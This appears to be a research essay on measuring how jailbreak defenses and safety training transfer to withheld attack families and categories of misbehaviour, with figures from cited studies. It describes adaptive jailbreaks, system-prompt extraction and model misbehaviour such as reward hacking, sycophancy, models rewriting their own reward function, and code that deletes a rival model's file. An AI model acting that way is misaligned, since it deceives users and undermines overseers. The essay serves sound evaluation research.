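Researchers usually use another model as a judge of whether a jailbreak worked, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. For AttentionSwitch, a human annotator labeled 180 responses to harmful prompts and agreed with the judge on 96.1% of them. The judge's error rate of about 4% is as large as the 3.6% attack success rate it was used to measure. The two versions of AttentionSwitch differ by 0.14 percentage points, or about 15 responses out of 10,575, which is too few to show which version is better.

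The larger concern for a withheld test is that the judge may be less accurate on some attack families than others. Suppose attacks from two families both succeed 20% of the time, but the judge recognizes 95% of the successes in one and 60% in the other. The measured success rates would be 19% and 12%, so the defense would seem to transfer better to the second family. *AttentionSwitch* gives the judge's agreement with the annotator for each defense but not for each attack type. Spreading the 180 checks over nine types would leave only about 20 per type, too few to detect a moderate difference in the judge's accuracy.

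*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges of jailbreak success with human labels. Five used the same underlying language model, so the differences among those five came mainly from their methods. On 330 responses from eight attack families, the best judge, JADES, was 95.2% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, and only 64.7% of the responses it labeled as successful jailbreaks were also labeled successful by people.

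Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge marked about 85 of the 330 answers as successful attacks, while people marked 73. The attack success rate would be about 26% by the judge's labels and 22% by the human labels. The judge counted about 30 failed attacks as successes and missed about 18 real successes, so the two rates are close largely because these errors canceled. The errors may not cancel within each attack family, and Mu doesn't report error rates by family, so we can't tell from the study how much those rates vary.

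Judges can also disagree because they define success differently. Some count any relevant answer that shows willingness to help, while others require specific and convincing information. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful and found that 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. A family of jailbreaks that often produces vague or garbled answers could therefore be rated dangerous by one judge and harmless by another.

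To correct for these errors, a researcher needs human labels for a sample from each family, including answers that the judge considered safe. If *s* is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes in a family, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the true success rate *p* can be estimated from the reported rate *q*:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example above, with no false successes, the second family's reported 12% becomes 0.12/0.60, or 20%. The correction works only if *s* and *f* are measured on attacks from that family against models with the same defense, because a defense can change the kind of answers a model gives.

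### Choosing a model by its withheld score

Picking the version of a defense that scores best on a withheld attack inflates the score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 20 versions each reject 90% of the attack's prompts in the long run, and the developer tests each on 235 prompts. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 93.7% on average. Testing all the versions on the same prompts makes the errors more alike and the inflation smaller.

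The code for MTK may contain an example of a misleading score. It sets a fixed random seed for each of four chat models, which determines the reference bank, the sampled attacks and other random parts of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues tried about 50 seeds per model and ranked them by average AUROC. The published seed came second on Llama 2 and first on the other three models, which would almost never happen if the seeds had been chosen arbitrarily. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer how the developers chose the seeds.

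The average AUROC varied little between seeds, but the results for individual attack families varied widely. On Mistral, the defense caught 100% of SAA prompts with the published seed, 30.3% with the median seed, and none with some seeds. A report of a single run should therefore include the range over several seeds, especially for a single withheld family.

The cleanest remedy is to split the attack families into three groups, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for a final test that the developer runs only once. The expanded version of Kang and colleagues' image benchmark allows this split.

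*AttentionSwitch* chose its defense's settings using a small separate set of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The two kinds of jailbreak therefore influenced even the version trained only on plain requests. This seems to have had little effect on that version's score, since it also rejected 96.4% of prompts from the six attack types used for neither training nor tuning. But five of those six are gradient attacks like GCG. Only the sixth, PAIR, is a really different method, and the defense rejected 93.8% of PAIR prompts.

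### Wear from repeated use

Even if every developer follows these rules, a public test becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. They learn which ideas score well, publish them and build on one another's work. After several rounds, the field has in effect tuned its defenses to the withheld attacks, although no team trained on them.

GCG and PAIR, both from 2023, appear in HarmBench, AttentionSwitch, the tests by Chen and colleagues, the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, and one of Mu's two datasets. Anyone designing a jailbreak defense in 2026 knows these attacks well, and the developers of the chat models may have trained against them. Without any added defense, Gemma 3 rejected 91.5% of the GCG prompts in the AttentionSwitch test and OpenChat rejected 35.3%. That gap could have other causes, but withholding an attack from the defense's training doesn't guarantee that the model it protects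 was never trained against that attack.

If defenses keep improving on the old prompts but do no better on new prompts made by the same methods, the test has probably stopped measuring real improvement. A renewable benchmark replaces its contents regularly. Its organizers can generate new prompts for each round, add unpublished attack families, keep part of the test private and limit how often each team may submit. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable unless the organizers also rerun some older defenses on the new prompts. Renewal is especially important for approaches like Rapid Response, where developers retrain a defense whenever a new jailbreak appears.

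### Weak attacks and attackers who adapt

A good score on a withheld attack is weak evidence for a defense if the attack rarely works on the undefended model. In the *AttentionSwitch* test, undefended Llama 3.1 rejected 97.5% of prompts from UAT, a gradient attack, and 94.5% of plain harmful requests, so the attack worked less often than asking directly. Researchers can't calibrate jailbreaks by size, so the best available guide to an attack's strength is its success rate without the defense. Publishing that rate for each attack family shows how much room there was for improvement.

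Even a strong attack may miss a defense's weaknesses if it wasn't designed or tuned against that defense. Attacks that are tailored in this way are called adaptive. AttentionSwitch's designers ran two adaptive attacks on the version trained only on plain requests, using GCG and PAIR to search for prompts that worked against the defended model itself. The table compares the percentage of these attacks rejected with the percentage for fixed prompts.

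| Attack and chat model | No defense | Defense, fixed prompts | Defense, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, average of five models | 69.5 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| PAIR, average of five models | 48.9 | 93.8 | 81.5 |
| GCG, DeepSeek 7B | 58.3 | 92.8 | 71.5 |
| PAIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 98.3 | 78.3 |

Averaged over both attacks and all five models, the attack success rate rose from 5.3% with fixed prompts to 14.8% with adaptive ones. This was still well below the 40.8% for undefended models, so much of the protection remained. On Llama 3.1, however, about three quarters of the apparent protection against PAIR disappeared. The defended model's rejection rate was only about 7 percentage points higher than the undefended model's, and with 235 prompts per test, that difference could be due to chance.

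These attacks were existing methods rerun against the defense. Someone who had studied how AttentionSwitch works might do better, so 14.8% is a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

AdvGuard's designers also tested it against two attacks that adapt their queries to the chat model's answers. Without a defense, these attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. With AdvGuard, they did so at most 1% of the time. This is good evidence that AdvGuard works against those two attacks, but neither was built to get around it, and the designers exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. They argue that avoiding detectable patterns would make extraction slower and more expensive, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports no test of an attacker who tries to avoid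 those patterns.

Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attackers had defeated many defenses that scored well on fixed attacks. A high score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defense will withstand an attacker who can study it and keep trying.

The same score can still be good evidence of transfer. If a model trained only on plain harmful requests rejects far more PAIR prompts than it did before, the training has improved something it didn't directly target, even if a better version of PAIR would get through. Testing on a withheld but fixed attack measures this kind of improvement, not worst-case security. The attack doesn't need to be the strongest available for this purpose, but it must succeed often enough without the defense for an improvement to show.

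## How would the same test be built for categories of misbehavior?

The equivalent for safety training is a leave-one-category-out test. Researchers train a model against every category of misbehavior except one, measure how often it misbehaves in the withheld category, and repeat with each category in turn. Suppose there are four categories: deceiving users, exploiting a flawed reward, sabotaging a task and using resources without permission. The test then needs at least six models. One gets no safety training, one is trained against all four categories, and the other four are each trained against a different set of three.

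Much of the difficulty in building the same test for misbehavior is deciding what counts as one category and keeping that category out of training. Both are hard because misbehavior has no equivalent of the formula that determines which changes belong to a pixel attack.

### Categories defined by mechanism

Categories should differ in how the misbehavior comes about, not just in its subject. Lying about medicines and lying about loans are the same kind of misbehavior, so training against one and testing on the other is an easy test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that, in three cases out of four, did about as well with some risk topics left out of its training as with all of them included. This result is weak evidence of protection against a different kind of misbehavior.

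How strongly misbehavior spreads from one setting to another may depend more on the task than on the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained to misbehave in one of 12 narrow settings, each combining a subject (medicine, sports or finance) with a task such as giving advice or summarizing. The misbehavior spread most strongly to settings with the same task.

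A single category of misbehavior can include several mechanisms. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior. They distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because its instructions tell it to, and warn that a fix for one may not work on the other. Categories with different names can also share a mechanism. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) as a form of reward hacking. On that view, a researcher who trains against reward hacking has not fully withheld sycophancy.

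*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by first building each task's mechanism as a small program, which determines what every action changes, how much reward the result earns and which sequences of actions break a rule. A language model then turns the program into a workplace task with its own documents and tools. In one mechanism, an agent can complete more jobs by making more external requests than it is allowed. In another, the reward depends on reports about a software repair, so the agent can raise its score without doing the repair. The same program can produce tasks set in a warehouse or a finance office, so researchers can keep all of these tasks out of training by excluding that program.

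No single distance between the trained and withheld categories is correct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting gaps in the environment, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", so withholding one while training against the other would be a fairly mild test. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a rough way to measure closeness, by checking whether a detector trained on one kind of reward hacking recognizes another. Detectors carried over well between sycophancy and padding answers (an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77), but poorly between either of these and cheating on coding tasks (0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing).

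Researchers could withhold closely related categories together, though this leaves fewer categories to test. They could also test at several distances from the training data: the same mechanism in a new setting, a new mechanism in the same category, and a new category. Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose held-out benchmarks with the same mechanism as the ones they trained for, so their main test doesn't test generalization to a new category. Researchers should settle the grouping before training any models, so that they can't redraw the boundaries after seeing which categories benefit.

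### Taking a category out of training

A category of misbehavior can also enter training through reward models, written rules and the choice of settings, so deleting the examples labeled with that category is not enough to withhold it from training.

Category labels don't reliably identify every example of a misbehavior. *STAR-1* (2025), a safety training set for reasoning models, sorts requests into eight categories, each with its own written policy, so a researcher can remove a category's examples and policy together. But its privacy category includes a request for help writing a deceptive email to steal banking details. A researcher withholding deception would have to find and remove that example too.

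A reward model causes a similar problem. If it learned from people's ratings to mark down lies, it will keep doing so after the researcher removes every example about lying from the main training data, so the researcher has to retrain it without those ratings. Shen uses a program instead of a learned reward model to apply the penalty. The program checks the agent's recorded actions and subtracts 1 from the reward if they break any rule of the task, so the penalty can't introduce information about an excluded mechanism.

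Broad written rules make it harder to withhold a single category. A rule such as "be honest with users" covers many forms of deception, so removing it may also change the training against other categories. Shen states the relevant rules in the task instructions during both training and testing. Shen's test therefore shows whether a model has learned to obey rules it can read, not whether it would recognize a kind of misbehavior that no rule mentions.

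The model that writes the training data may also matter. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model's attitudes passed to other models through ordinary instruction data, even after researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. Examples written by a model with full safety training might therefore give some protection against the withheld category without mentioning it. Generating the examples with the untreated model is safer, and it looks practical, since 74% of the training methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected used the target model's own outputs.

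### Text the model has already read

Researchers can rarely remove a category of misbehavior from pretraining, because pretraining text contains many descriptions of lying, cheating and sabotage, including by AI systems. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that anyone who starts from a pretrained model is also using its entire pretraining dataset.

CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, had seemed to generalize well from photographs to drawings and other artwork. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that versions trained only on natural photographs did much worse on artwork than versions trained on equally large samples that included some artwork. So much of the apparent generalization came from artwork in the training data.

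Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found a way to detect when success on a withheld category comes largely from pretraining. They took a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on several styles of picture, and tested it on a style they had withheld. They compared updating the whole network with updating only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. When the withheld style was photographs, which are common in ImageNet, the two versions scored 97.4% and 97.7%. When it was sketches, they scored 77.1% and 45.9%. The further training had contributed little to the result on photographs. A safety researcher could try the same comparison by updating only a small part of a language model. If misbehavior in the withheld category fell as much as it did when the whole model was updated, the improvement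 would probably depend heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining.

Pretraining text can also change how a language model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI conduct. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects of such text weakened during later training but did not disappear.

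Comparing each model with an untreated one removes part of the problem, because both were pretrained on the same text. But pretraining may also have taught the model to associate deception with sabotage, as traits of a badly behaved AI. Training against deception could then reduce sabotage through that association. A developer would be right to count this as transfer, since the deployed model will have the same association, but it would not be evidence about misbehavior that nobody has written about.

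One way to study such misbehavior is to pretrain models on filtered text, which is expensive and probably limits the experiment to small models. Another is to invent new categories. In Shen's study, an automated process produced seven usable new workflows from 24 requests, including one in which editing a document cancels an earlier approval. The specific rules may be new to the model, but the general idea of ignoring an approval process is not. In either case, it helps to start from a model without safety training, because a released chat model may already have been trained against the withheld category.

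### A fair baseline and equal training

The untreated baseline should get the same amount of further training as the other models, but without the safety training. Further training can weaken a model's safety even when the data are harmless, which is why *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* compares all its models with a common fine-tuned baseline. If researchers used the original model as the baseline, this damage could hide a benefit from the safety training.

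Ordinary training can also teach the misbehavior. On Shen's external-request task, the starting model broke the rules in 27.1% of attempts. After training on task reward alone it broke them in 75.0%, and after training that included the penalty, in 8.3%. The penalty therefore appears to reduce violations by 67 or 19 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Both figures are worth reporting, because the larger isolates the effect of the penalty and the smaller shows how much safer the final model is than the starting model.

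Leaving out one of four equal categories removes a quarter of the safety examples. Researchers can replace them with harmless examples, which keeps the training against each remaining category the same, or with more examples from the other three categories, which keeps the total amount of safety training the same. Harmless examples make the better main comparison because the model then differs from one trained on all four categories only in the withheld category. Adding examples from the other categories checks whether a weak result was due to having less safety data.

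When training stops also matters. Shen compared models trained on sets in which 25% or 100% of tasks offered a profitable violation. After equal training, the 25% model committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts at the external-request task, and the 100% model did so in 81.3%. With more training, the 25% model reached 97.9%. A comparison made only at the earlier point would have suggested that the 25% mixture protected against violations, when it only delayed them. Researchers should save each model at several stages of training and test every saved version.

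### Temptation and excessive caution

Image benchmarks run each attack at several sizes. A misbehavior test similarly needs to run each category at several levels of incentive, because a model that behaves well when it has little to gain may behave badly when the honest route is slow or keeps failing.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two tools for the same job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors. The test then adds six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and resources, and raises the intensity step by step. Models chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure rose.

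Wording can affect a model's behavior as much as pressure does. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini chose those tools 59.3% of the time, up from 15.8%. A leave-one-category-out test should therefore include versions in which the names don't reveal the misbehavior, because otherwise a model could do well by avoiding alarming words.

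Shen's tasks measure temptation more exactly, as the highest reward available by breaking the rules minus the highest available by following them. Each task also has an honest solution that meets its basic goal, so researchers can distinguish a model that works within the rules from one that gives up.

That separation is essential, because a model that refuses everything will never misbehave. In an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents searched for training methods that improved a model's score on HarmBench. The methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. In this experiment or a similar one on another benchmark, one method left a model complying with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

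The best check uses pairs of tasks that differ only in what the model is allowed to do. In one of Shen's pairs, a model trained with the penalty made 9 external requests under a strict limit and 17 under a looser one, and broke no rules either time. It completed 71% of the work under the strict limit and 100% under the looser one. A model that had learned to avoid external requests in general would not have made more of them when the limit was loosened.

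General ability needs checking too, since a less capable model may exploit rewards less often because it can't find the exploit. The check has to be sensitive enough to detect a loss of ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner required each method to preserve performance on three ability tests, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method would fail only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of their main experiments, by as much as 12 points, and all ten passed.

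### Choosing settings without looking

As with withheld attacks, researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight without looking at results on the withheld category.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies this problem for image classifiers that are trained on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and then tested on a new one. It argues that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings, and it compares three ways of choosing them. The table shows how each would work in a misbehavior test. The last two columns show accuracy on colored digits, where the link between color and label changes from one domain to the next. "Invariant" refers to Invariant Risk Minimization, a method designed to ignore such unstable links.

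| Choose the settings that do best on | Ordinary training (%) | Invariant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the categories in training | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training category, left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The withheld category itself | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The invariant method leads by almost 12 points only in the last row, where the settings were chosen using results on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods across seven datasets and found that, when settings were chosen the same way for every method, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Claims that a new kind of safety training transfers better should be checked under the same condition.

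The first rule assumes that the withheld category resembles the ones in training. The second assumes only that all the categories come from some wider population, which is closer to a safety researcher's question, but it requires training many more models. With four categories and five candidate settings, it takes 30 extra models, because each setting has to be tried on all six pairs of categories. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) reports 61 training runs for one method on five image datasets, and notes that researchers rarely use the second rule because it takes so much work. The second rule doesn't clearly give better results either. With ordinary training, the first rule did 3.2 points better on average over the seven datasets, though only about 0.8 points better when the colored digits are excluded.

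A less demanding option is the three-way split already recommended for attack families, with one category reserved for choosing settings. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this with medical data, reserving a separate environment for validation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner similarly used their held-out benchmarks to pick the best of the leading methods, then ran a behavioral audit that had played no part in any choice.

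Researchers should also use the same settings for all the withheld categories, which leaves less room to fit the settings to any one test. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose settings by looking at the test domains. In one set of three domains, this raised average accuracy by 0.49 points when each domain had its own settings, but by only 0.10 when all three shared the same ones.

### The transfer ratio

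The result for each withheld category depends on three misbehavior rates, all measured in that category. *B* is the rate for the untreated baseline, *A* is the rate for the model trained against all categories, and *W* is the rate for the model trained with this category withheld. The transfer ratio is

$$T=\frac{B-W}{B-A}$$

The numerator is the improvement without direct training, and the denominator is the improvement with it. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means that training on only the other categories worked as well as also including the withheld one. A negative ratio means training on the other categories made the withheld misbehavior more common.

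In an invented example, the untreated model exploits flawed rewards in 40% of runs, the model trained against all four categories does so in 5%, and the model trained against the three categories other than reward exploitation does so in 26%. The transfer ratio is (40 − 26)/(40 − 5), or 0.4.

With 200 independent runs per model, the 14-point drop has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{200}+\frac{0.26\times0.74}{200}}\approx 0.046$$

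The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 9 points, so the true drop is plausibly between 5 and 23 points. A similar calculation puts the ratio between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs. The runs also have to be independent, so repeated attempts at the same few scenarios would narrow the margin less.

The model trained on all categories serves the same purpose as ATA in the image benchmark, which is the best accuracy that training against an attack achieves. Unlike UAR, the transfer ratio subtracts the baseline. A UAR-style score for the invented example would compare the shares of runs without misbehavior, giving 74/95, or 78%, but the untreated model would already score 60/95, or 63%. The untreated model's transfer ratio is always 0.

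Chen, Wen and Kirchner also subtract the baseline, but they divide the improvement by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The withheld model in the example closes 14/40, or 35%, of that gap. The transfer ratio is higher because even direct training closes only 35/40 of the gap. Their measure is suited to judging how much of the problem remains, while the transfer ratio measures how much the model lost by not training on the category.

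The ratio becomes unstable when direct training makes little difference, because the denominator is then close to zero. Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoid some of these cases by using a benchmark only if the untrained model scores between 5% and 90%. If the test has several levels of temptation, researchers can add up the improvements across levels before dividing. The next table extends the invented example this way.

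| Temptation | Baseline (%) | All categories (%) | Category withheld (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 40 | 5 | 26 | 0.40 |
| High | 75 | 20 | 64 | 0.20 |
| Combined | | | | 0.31 |

The combined improvement is 31 points out of a possible 99. A researcher who tested only at low temptation would have reported twice as much transfer.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. If ordinary training had raised the medium baseline from 40% to 70%, the ratio would have risen from 0.40 to 0.68 with no change in the rates for the two safety-trained models. Researchers should therefore publish all three rates alongside the ratio.

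More runs make each ratio more precise, but four categories still give only four observations about transfer in general. If the four ratios were 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 (also invented), their average would be 0.45, with a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.87. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because calculating it assumes that the categories are a random sample of possible misbehavior and that the four results are independent. In practice, researchers choose categories they know how to test, and any two of the models share two of their three training categories.

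Chance in training adds further uncertainty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new random choices at every stage. Doing the same with six models would take 18 training runs, not counting the runs needed to choose settings.

### Leaving one out or training on one alone

An alternative is to train each model against a single category and test it on all the others. This requires the same number of safety-trained models, but it instead measures how well training against one category generalizes to the rest.

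Training against every category but one mimics the situation of a developer who has trained against all known kinds of misbehavior and wants to know how well this protects against an unknown kind. Training against a single category and testing on the others shows which categories are connected. Four categories give 12 such results, one for each ordered pair, and order matters because training against one category may reduce another without the reverse being true. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* has 12 settings, which give 132 results, but it trained misbehavior into models, and training it out may not generalize in the same way.

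Training on several categories together may transfer well even if training on each one alone transfers poorly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimize for one benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The model may have learned something specific to the first benchmark that more varied training would have discouraged.

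A leave-one-out test can also overstate how well training generalizes, because a high transfer ratio may be due entirely to one training category that closely resembles the withheld one. If sycophancy falls because the model was trained against padded answers, that is little evidence that training would reduce a new category of misbehavior that resembles none of the training categories.

Shen uses both designs, but for different purposes. To test useful skills, Shen trained models on four mechanisms, tested them on a fifth, and found that the skills carried over. To test safety, Shen trained models only on the software repair mechanism and measured the rate of profitable violations in a resource allocation task. The rate fell from 45.2% without the penalty to 27.4% with it. These rates can serve as *B* and *W*. A transfer ratio would also need *A*, the rate for a model trained against violations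 in the allocation task itself.

The leave-one-out test is more relevant to a developer deciding how far to trust a model's safety training. Adding the four single-category models raises the total from six models to ten and lets the developer check whether a good result came from training on a single neighboring category.

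## What have tests across categories of misbehavior found so far?

The closest experiments so far have found no reliable transfer between categories of misbehavior. Training on one category has reduced misbehavior in another in some models, barely changed it in others, and sometimes made it worse. None of these experiments is a full leave-one-category-out test. Most involve a single category or benchmark at a time, and none measures all three rates needed to calculate the transfer ratio.

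### Misbehavior can spread between categories

Teaching a model one narrow kind of misbehavior can produce many others, so at least some categories are linked. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws and not mention the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, got a similar result with bad financial advice. They fine-tuned open models on 3,000 questions about money with subtly reckless answers, such as advice to put an emergency fund into volatile assets. They asked the models 56 open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated each coherent answer from 0 to 100 for how well it matched human values, and on average 18.0% of the answers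 scored below 30. This average excludes models that did not misbehave after fine-tuning, and the rate varied widely among the others (a standard deviation of 19 points).

Training examples can lead to misbehavior without containing any. In another experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. When users later gave wrong answers, the models agreed with them 77.6% of the time on average. Some of this sycophancy may predate the fine-tuning, but the models probably learned from the examples to confirm whatever the user says.

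A developer needs good behavior to spread. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether good and bad behavior spread to new tasks. They trained assistants on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task, beginning with sycophancy. In a small share of trials, the resulting models rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks made this reward tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

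Denison and colleagues retrained their models against mild gaming and then tested them for reward tampering, a severe kind that the retraining left out, so this comes close to a test on a withheld category. It lacks a model trained directly against reward tampering, which would show how much improvement was possible. Denison and colleagues had also taught their models the mild forms first, so the retraining may have partly reversed the training that led to the tampering. That is probably easier than preventing misbehavior with another cause.

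### Refusal training and harmful code

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, trained models on one category and tested them on a very different one. They trained the models to refuse harmful questions, using 100 harmful questions with refusals, plus 100 harmless questions with ordinary answers so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The test took place during a later stage of training, in which the models practiced programming problems and a computer automatically ran their code. Zhang and colleagues added a temptation to the instructions. In one scenario, a developer complains that another team's new model will make all his work worthless. A model that misbehaves solves the programming problem but slips in a line that deletes the rival model's file.

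They wrote 108 such scenarios, split equally between three levels. The instructions explicitly tell the model to do something harmful at the first level, only hint at it at the second, and give only background facts at the third. A scenario counts as risky if harmful code appears at least once during the training run. Before any refusal training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced harmful code in 74.4% of the scenarios that gave only background facts.

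Refusal training barely lowered the Llama model's overall risk score, but it significantly lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on harmful answers slightly raised the risk in both Qwen models and, unexpectedly, lowered it in Llama. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that refusal training doesn't reliably reduce these risks, which is fair, although two of their three models did improve.

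However, the improvement in the Qwen models may not be an example of transfer to a distant category. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model wrote harmful code before the refusal training.

| Model | Explicit instruction | Hint | Background facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |

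More than half of the total risk in each Qwen model came from scenarios with explicit instructions, the first level. Refusing an explicit instruction to do harm is close to what the models learned in refusal training. The scores after that training average all three levels, so the whole improvement could have come from the first. The third level is the best test of transfer, because the model has to decide for itself not to cause harm.

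The result for Llama is also less clear than it looks. A scenario counts as risky if it produces even one piece of harmful code, so the score can stay the same even when the model misbehaves much less often. Suppose a training run includes 1,000 attempts at programming problems, and refusal training cuts the share with harmful code from 10% to 1%. At least one attempt would still almost certainly contain harmful code, so the scenario would count as risky with or without refusal training.

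This experiment measures, in three models, one of the ordered pairs that a single-category design would need. To calculate a transfer ratio, Zhang and colleagues would have to train another model directly against writing harmful code. They would also need a baseline fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, because they compared the refusal-trained models with the original ones.

They also found evidence that ordinary training affects this kind of misbehavior. When they rewarded Llama only for correct code in a scenario about leaking data, harmful code quickly became rarer. The model tended to write purely harmful code instead of hiding it inside a working solution, so those attempts earned less reward. When they added a reward for following instructions, harmful code became more common over training. That increase is not surprising, because the scenario explicitly instructed the model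 to do harm. Still, these results mean that a change in misbehavior after safety training could come from other rewards used at the same stage.

A low rate of misbehavior can also mean that the model paid no attention to the temptation. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B wrote harmful code in 3.3% of the scenarios that gave background facts in the instructions. Zhang and colleagues read its outputs and found that it concentrated on the programming problem and tended to disregard the rest. When they put the same facts in a file that the model had to find and open, the rate rose to 84.2%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 5.8% to 69.2%. The second setup also let the models run commands as agents, so the location of the facts may not explain the whole difference. Still, evaluators who see a low rate in a withheld category should check that the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

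### The same training can reduce one category and increase another

Consistency training teaches a model to give answers that agree with each other. In a typical version, the model answers a prompt several times, a scoring rule picks one answer, and the model trains on that answer. The method is popular because it needs few or no human labels. It doesn't target any category of misbehavior, so one might expect it to leave misbehavior roughly unchanged.

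Africa and Mani found that it doesn't. They fine-tuned each model to show one kind of misbehavior, then applied consistency training with new prompts of the same kind and measured how the misbehavior changed. The table shows the average change in percentage points for five versions of consistency training and for a simpler comparison, in which the model trained on its own most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. "Spurious correlation" means judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance, which is closer to an ordinary error than to misbehavior.

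| Misbehavior taught first | Rate before (%) | Consistency training, 7–20 billion parameters | Simple self-training, 7–9 billion | Consistency training, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −9.1 | −7.1 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | −0.3 | +1.2 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +4.2 | −0.7 | +8.2 |

In the smaller models, consistency training reduced reward hacking on average but increased sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy is the more dependable result, appearing in about three quarters of all runs. The five versions in the table reduced reward hacking in only 58% of runs on the smaller models. One version, which picks among answers generated in three different ways, cut reward hacking by 27.7 points. The other four cut it by an average of about 4.5 points, less than simple self-training did.

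Most of the average fall in reward hacking may therefore come from further training of almost any kind. Without the self-training comparison, a researcher could have credited the whole 9.1-point fall to consistency. A leave-one-category-out test needs an equally trained baseline for the same reason.

The emergent misalignment row is the closest this experiment comes to testing transfer, because the consistency training used only questions about money and the test questions were about other things. In the smaller models, the rate fell by an average of only 1.8 points, from 18.0. In the 70-billion-parameter models, it fell by an average of 22.2 points, so they must have started from a higher rate than the one in the table.

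The results for the largest models are weaker evidence. Africa and Mani trained two of them, with one random starting point each, so the ten runs behind each figure come from applying five methods to the same two models. They also used different training settings for these models. But reward hacking rose in all ten runs, so it is risky to assume that a result from small models will hold in large ones.

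#### Why the categories might respond differently

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle misbehavior and strengthens coherent misbehavior. A sycophantic model does much the same thing every time, validating and praising the user, whereas reward hacking takes many forms, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing the test cases. When they compared training answers from a small model and a large one, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If larger models exploit rewards more uniformly, this could also explain why reward hacking rose in them.

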